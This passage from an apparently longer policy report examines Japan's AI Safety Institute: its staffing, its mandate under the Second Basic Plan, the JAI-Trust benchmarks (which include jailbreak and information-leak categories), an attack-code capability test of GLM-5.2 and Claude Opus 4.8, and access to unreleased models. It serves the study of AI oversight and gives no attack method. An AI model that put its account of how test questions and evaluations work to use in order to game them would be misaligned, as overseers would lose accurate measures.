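The subcommittee did not repeat the figure of 60 or set a new one. It also did not explicitly mention joint responsibility, but it presumably still wanted it, since it referred back to the December proposal. The subcommittee did give figures for other requests, including about 1 trillion yen over five years for the use of AI in science and at least 3,000 advanced AI researchers over the same period.

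The white paper calls for at least doubling the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy office, not of J-AISI. The office needs people who understand both AI and government, and could compete with J-AISI for the same officials.

The LDP's legal proposals concentrated on the government's powers over companies. The party wanted the Cabinet Office to consider penalties and other measures against malicious companies that ignore requests under Article 16 of the AI Act. It also mistakenly said the Act gave J-AISI's establishment a legal basis. The Act does not mention the institute, which was already more than a year old when parliament passed the Act.

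### The position by December 2026

J-AISI replaced its six teams with three groups during this period. Its overview of 1 July 2026 lists the groups as strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification, but does not give a headcount. J-AISI's legal position inside IPA did not change, and the Cabinet Office still ran the liaison council of ministries.

The Cabinet adopted the second Basic Plan on 14 July, and Japan's Cabinet Office listed strengthening J-AISI among its measures in a slide deck that month. On staffing, the Cabinet Office cited the first plan and still described the doubling as a government intention. This is only weak evidence that J-AISI's staff had not yet doubled, because the deck reuses old material. One slide refers to a December 2023 meeting as taking place "last December".

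As of early December 2026, no figures are readily available for J-AISI's staff size, its share of the fiscal 2026 budget, or its funding request for fiscal 2027. It is also unclear whether IPA's new pay rules are in force, how many of the 13 secondees arrived, or whether the government has drafted a bill to make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible.

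## What the institute is asked to test, and what it can test

In April 2026 the Cabinet Office drew up a plan that organised J-AISI's work into four activities, and in July the Cabinet added tests of highly capable models for threats to national security. J-AISI has since published scores for how well some AI models write attack code. Nothing published by early December 2026 shows that the institute had tested a frontier model before release.

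### Four activities

Under the Cabinet Office's draft plan of 7 April, J-AISI's purpose is to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. To do this, it is to develop standards for judging AI, evaluate AI itself, gather and analyse information, and lead international cooperation.

J-AISI's two guides from 2024 were for assessing systems built on language models. The new assessment tools, which could be guidelines, benchmarks or certificates, would also cover AI agents and AI-controlled machines, with separate versions for fields such as health care and robotics. The Cabinet Office is also considering guidelines for AI models to read, and mentions Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer trains a model on a written set of principles. J-AISI would also help AIST write international standards and supply technical knowledge for a scheme in which independent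 bodies certify AI products.

Evaluation would be the biggest change. In a table of J-AISI's past and future work, the Cabinet Office listed no past work under evaluation. J-AISI would build a test environment with partners such as IPA and NICT to test whether new models could be seriously misused. It would start with new products from companies that have signed memoranda with it. The roadmap includes tests for deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical and biological weapons.

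J-AISI would also collect reports of AI incidents and newly found weaknesses, including foreign cases that existing reporting channels miss. It would share them with the National Security Secretariat, the National Cybersecurity Office, the Ministry of Defence and others. When the government investigates harm under Article 16 of the AI Act, J-AISI would give technical help, for example on deepfakes or biased hiring systems. The Cabinet Office also wants an arrangement that brings these agencies together with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for serious international incidents.

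The international work includes sharing methods with other institutes, helping emerging economies build their own expertise, and testing models that worry several countries.

### The "Japanese model"

The Cabinet Office says its "Japanese model" takes the best parts of three others. In its account, Britain and the United States build testing capacity inside government, the European Union relies on law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea work through open-source tools and research communities. In Japan, industry and government would write benchmarks together, and the government would run the tests and use the results in policy. J-AISI would also help draft voluntary or binding rules where the government wanted them.

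This division of labour has a practical advantage, because a company that makes medical software knows which errors would hurt a patient and is more likely to use a benchmark it helped to write. But the company would also influence how hard the test is, and developers can train models to answer the questions once they are public. J-AISI would therefore need to keep some questions of its own secret, especially on weapons and cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's plan to use security clearances at J-AISI would make that easier.

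### What the working group disagreed about

The working group that advised on the redesign left open how broad J-AISI's role should be. Japan's Cabinet Office recorded the members' comments without naming them. One member thought it debatable whether J-AISI should deal with national security at all, and expected it to provide only technical support. Another wanted J-AISI to handle the concerns of citizens, companies and the government together, including those about national security, because Japan had too few specialists to divide among separate bodies.

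The plan kept national security as one of J-AISI's three missions. J-AISI is to help prevent events that endanger the state by collecting and analysing information and acting early. But the narrower view persisted in *JAI-Trust* (村上, 2026), Akiko Murakami's slides for an event on 21 May, in which she wrote that J-AISI would contribute to this mission "from the technical side".

Members also disagreed about whether J-AISI should try to relieve public fears. Some hoped it would, but doubted it had the resources. Another member took a sounder position for a testing body. This member was wary of making relief the aim, and wanted the government to state accurately where the risks lie and let users decide for themselves.

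The group repeatedly asked which work should come first. The April roadmap hardly sets priorities, since it has J-AISI starting on all four activities in fiscal 2026, even though the institute was still trying to grow to 60 people. One member suggested that if J-AISI could not spare people to improve public understanding, the Cabinet Office's AI office should do it.

### The second Basic Plan

The four activities return in the plan that the Cabinet adopted in July, which the government published in English as the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026). The passages on J-AISI differ from those in the first plan in several ways:

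| | First Basic Plan, December 2025 | Second Basic Plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to evaluate | AI models, for safety and "broader appropriateness" | AI models and controls such as guardrails; highly capable models for threats to national security; models' cyber abilities |
| Emergencies | No specific task | Information sharing in a crisis |
| Use of results | Establish what risks exist and take "necessary measures" | Connect results to systems, guidelines and ministries' own practice |
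| Staff | About double, immediately | An unspecified increase, partly by hiring technical experts |
| Benchmark for size | UK AISI | None |

These passages no longer give a staffing number, and they mention UK AISI only as a partner with which Japan exchanges views on evaluation and standards. The lack of a number makes it harder to hold the government to its promise, but the emphasis on technical experts suits J-AISI's needs.

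The Cabinet also made the evaluation environment part of J-AISI's expansion. Its first plan had left test facilities to ministries without naming J-AISI. The Cabinet added the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees NICT, to the ministries responsible for the expansion. That should help if J-AISI is to build the environment with NICT.

The new national security task is less exact in the Japanese draft than in the English translation, which calls for "proactive evaluation of highly capable frontier AI". Where the translation has "proactive", the Cabinet Office's draft has *sekkyokuteki*, which means active or vigorous and does not imply testing before release. "Frontier" also seems to be the translators' addition, since the draft has only "high-performance AI". They also translated high-performance AI chips as "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors". The Cabinet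 did not set a threshold in these passages for which models J-AISI should test.

A bad test result would also not oblige any ministry to act. The AI Strategic Headquarters would collect what J-AISI and others learn and encourage ministries to review their own rules. A company that lends J-AISI a model voluntarily may still hesitate if the findings could lead to new regulation.

### Claude Mythos and cyberattacks

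On 7 April 2026, the date of the Cabinet Office's draft plan for J-AISI, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's hacking ability. UK AISI tested the model, and its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a clear step up from earlier models. Mythos continued the improvement in capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, and made a larger gain in simulated attacks that take several steps.

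In May, Murakami cited Mythos to explain why Japan needed its own tests. She argued that the most advanced models were beginning to find weaknesses and support attacks faster and on a larger scale than humans could, so someone had to measure what the models could do. She noted that UK AISI was already testing various models, while J-AISI was still building the capacity to do so.

The Cabinet described the same danger in the July plan's passages on cyberattacks, though it did not name Mythos. It was concerned about agents that find a weakness, work out an attack, carry it out and correct it on their own. Much of its response is defensive. Under a package called Project YATA-Shield, the government will warn operators of critical infrastructure and use highly capable models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. J-AISI will collect information on models' cyber abilities and evaluate them.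 The Cabinet Secretariat leads this work together with eleven other ministries and agencies, so J-AISI's role is small.

The case for a Japanese testing body predates Mythos, which probably made it more urgent. The LDP had already asked for cybersecurity evaluation in December 2025.

### The evaluation tool and the benchmarks

J-AISI acknowledged in slides on its fiscal 2026 plans that it had so far mainly made yardsticks and now needed to use them. The most developed example is the free evaluation tool it released in September 2025, which contractors helped build.

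To run the tests and produce scores, J-AISI reused existing open-source software such as Inspect, which UK AISI developed. It focused its own work on test data and questions based on its evaluation guide. In the automatic checks, the software puts a set of questions to the AI system and gives the answers numerical scores. Other checks review the company's procedures and need a person to judge, for instance, whether the company keeps track of where its data came from, or whether it has written a system card, a document that describes a model and its tests.

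In October 2025 J-AISI set up a task force of about ten companies to discuss where the tool did and did not fit their business. J-AISI planned to use their comments to draw up improvements from fiscal 2026. Company feedback suits a tool that companies use to check their own products, but testing whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid also requires attack scenarios and the skill to push a model to its limits.

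JAI-Trust, the project that Murakami presented in May, is more ambitious. It is to produce safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan, and she described them as the foundation of J-AISI's future test environment. The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, reported that nearly 500 people took part in the event. Eight groups are working on the benchmarks:

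- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false information
- risks specific to particular fields
- jailbreaks
- information leaks
- AI agents
- security

Satoshi Sekine, who gave the overview, is a deputy director of J-AISI and also belongs to NII, which built the earlier Japanese-language safety data. J-AISI is taking a larger part in designing JAI-Trust.

J-AISI has also outlined a test for robots. Software would generate many three-dimensional scenes, each with a possible danger. In one, a care robot is pushing a wheelchair near an escalator and has to choose a route that avoids it. The same robot could lead a child by the hand onto the escalator. The aim is to show that the chance of a dangerous choice stays below an acceptable limit. In October 2026 J-AISI added education and geographic AI to the fields it wants to cover in its trials with industry, which already included health care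 and robotics.

### A test of attack skills

J-AISI has tested how well AI models develop attack code, which is the closest it has come to the British kind of evaluation. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 2.80 out of 16 points on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. J-AISI judged such models' ability to develop attack code to be "limited".

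This is useful for a government to know because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, though it can withdraw or add safeguards to one that it runs on its own servers. GLM-5.2 scored a little over half as many points as Claude, which scored only about a third of the maximum. The result will soon be out of date as new open-weight models appear, and it offers little reassurance about a model as capable as Mythos.

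GLM-5.2 was already public when J-AISI tested it, so the institute needed no permission, and the test does not count as a pre-release evaluation.

### Developers and foreign partners

J-AISI needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models. It signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 and another with OpenAI in May 2026. The main terms of the Anthropic memorandum do not include early testing. The Cabinet Office hopes to use such memoranda to test the companies' "new products", which could mean models before or just after their launch. J-AISI's list of international activities up to October 2026 includes both memoranda but no test of an unreleased model.

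Even an institute with much more experience than J-AISI cannot count on early access to models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says that in September 2026 Anthropic gave American organisations access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release but did not give it to UK AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of its pre-release evaluations, and the decision raised fears of protectionism among American developers. Even if J-AISI grew to the size of UK AISI, its benchmark, its access could still depend on decisions made in the United States.

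Other institutes can help J-AISI improve its methods. J-AISI belongs to a ten-member international network, which in February 2026 dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. J-AISI has led work on the network's joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their results. The reports on the second and third rounds came out in July 2025. Comparing results can show where a score depends on the language or the tester's method, which matters for Japan's plans.

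In January 2026, J-AISI also hosted the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI in Japan with the Cabinet Office. According to J-AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*, the aim was for safety bodies, large technology companies and startups to exchange views.

The workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026 was more technical. It was the first of its kind between the two and had 30 participants. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, and both sides discussed how to test models across languages and cultures. The South Korean side presented its red teaming of models that handle more than text. J-AISI can learn from that work, since the detailed example in its own red-teaming guide is a text-based system. In its notice of 16 October, J-AISI called the workshop groundwork for regular exchanges but announced no signed agreement or date for a joint project.

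### Which limit matters most

A shortage of skilled testers is probably J-AISI's biggest constraint for now. Lack of access cannot explain why it tested so little in its first two years, because it could have downloaded open-weight models and used commercial ones through paid services. Lack of legal power is an even weaker explanation, since UK AISI tested Mythos Preview without a statutory right to demand access. Such a right would do little for J-AISI until it has people who can examine the models.

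Computing is a more serious constraint, especially for large open-weight models that J-AISI has to run itself, though the supplementary budget can pay for some of it. The judgement that dangerous-capability tests require is harder to buy. When a model fails to write working attack code, a tester has to know whether the model lacks the skill or would have succeeded with better instructions and tools. An inexperienced team could easily mistake the second case for the first and report that a dangerous model is safe.

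If J-AISI recruits such people, access will become the main obstacle to testing models before release. The Cabinet has promised to keep the AI Act under review, so it could eventually consider legally requiring developers to submit models. A foreign developer might respond by launching its model later in Japan, or not at all, which would conflict with the government's goal of increasing AI use in the country.
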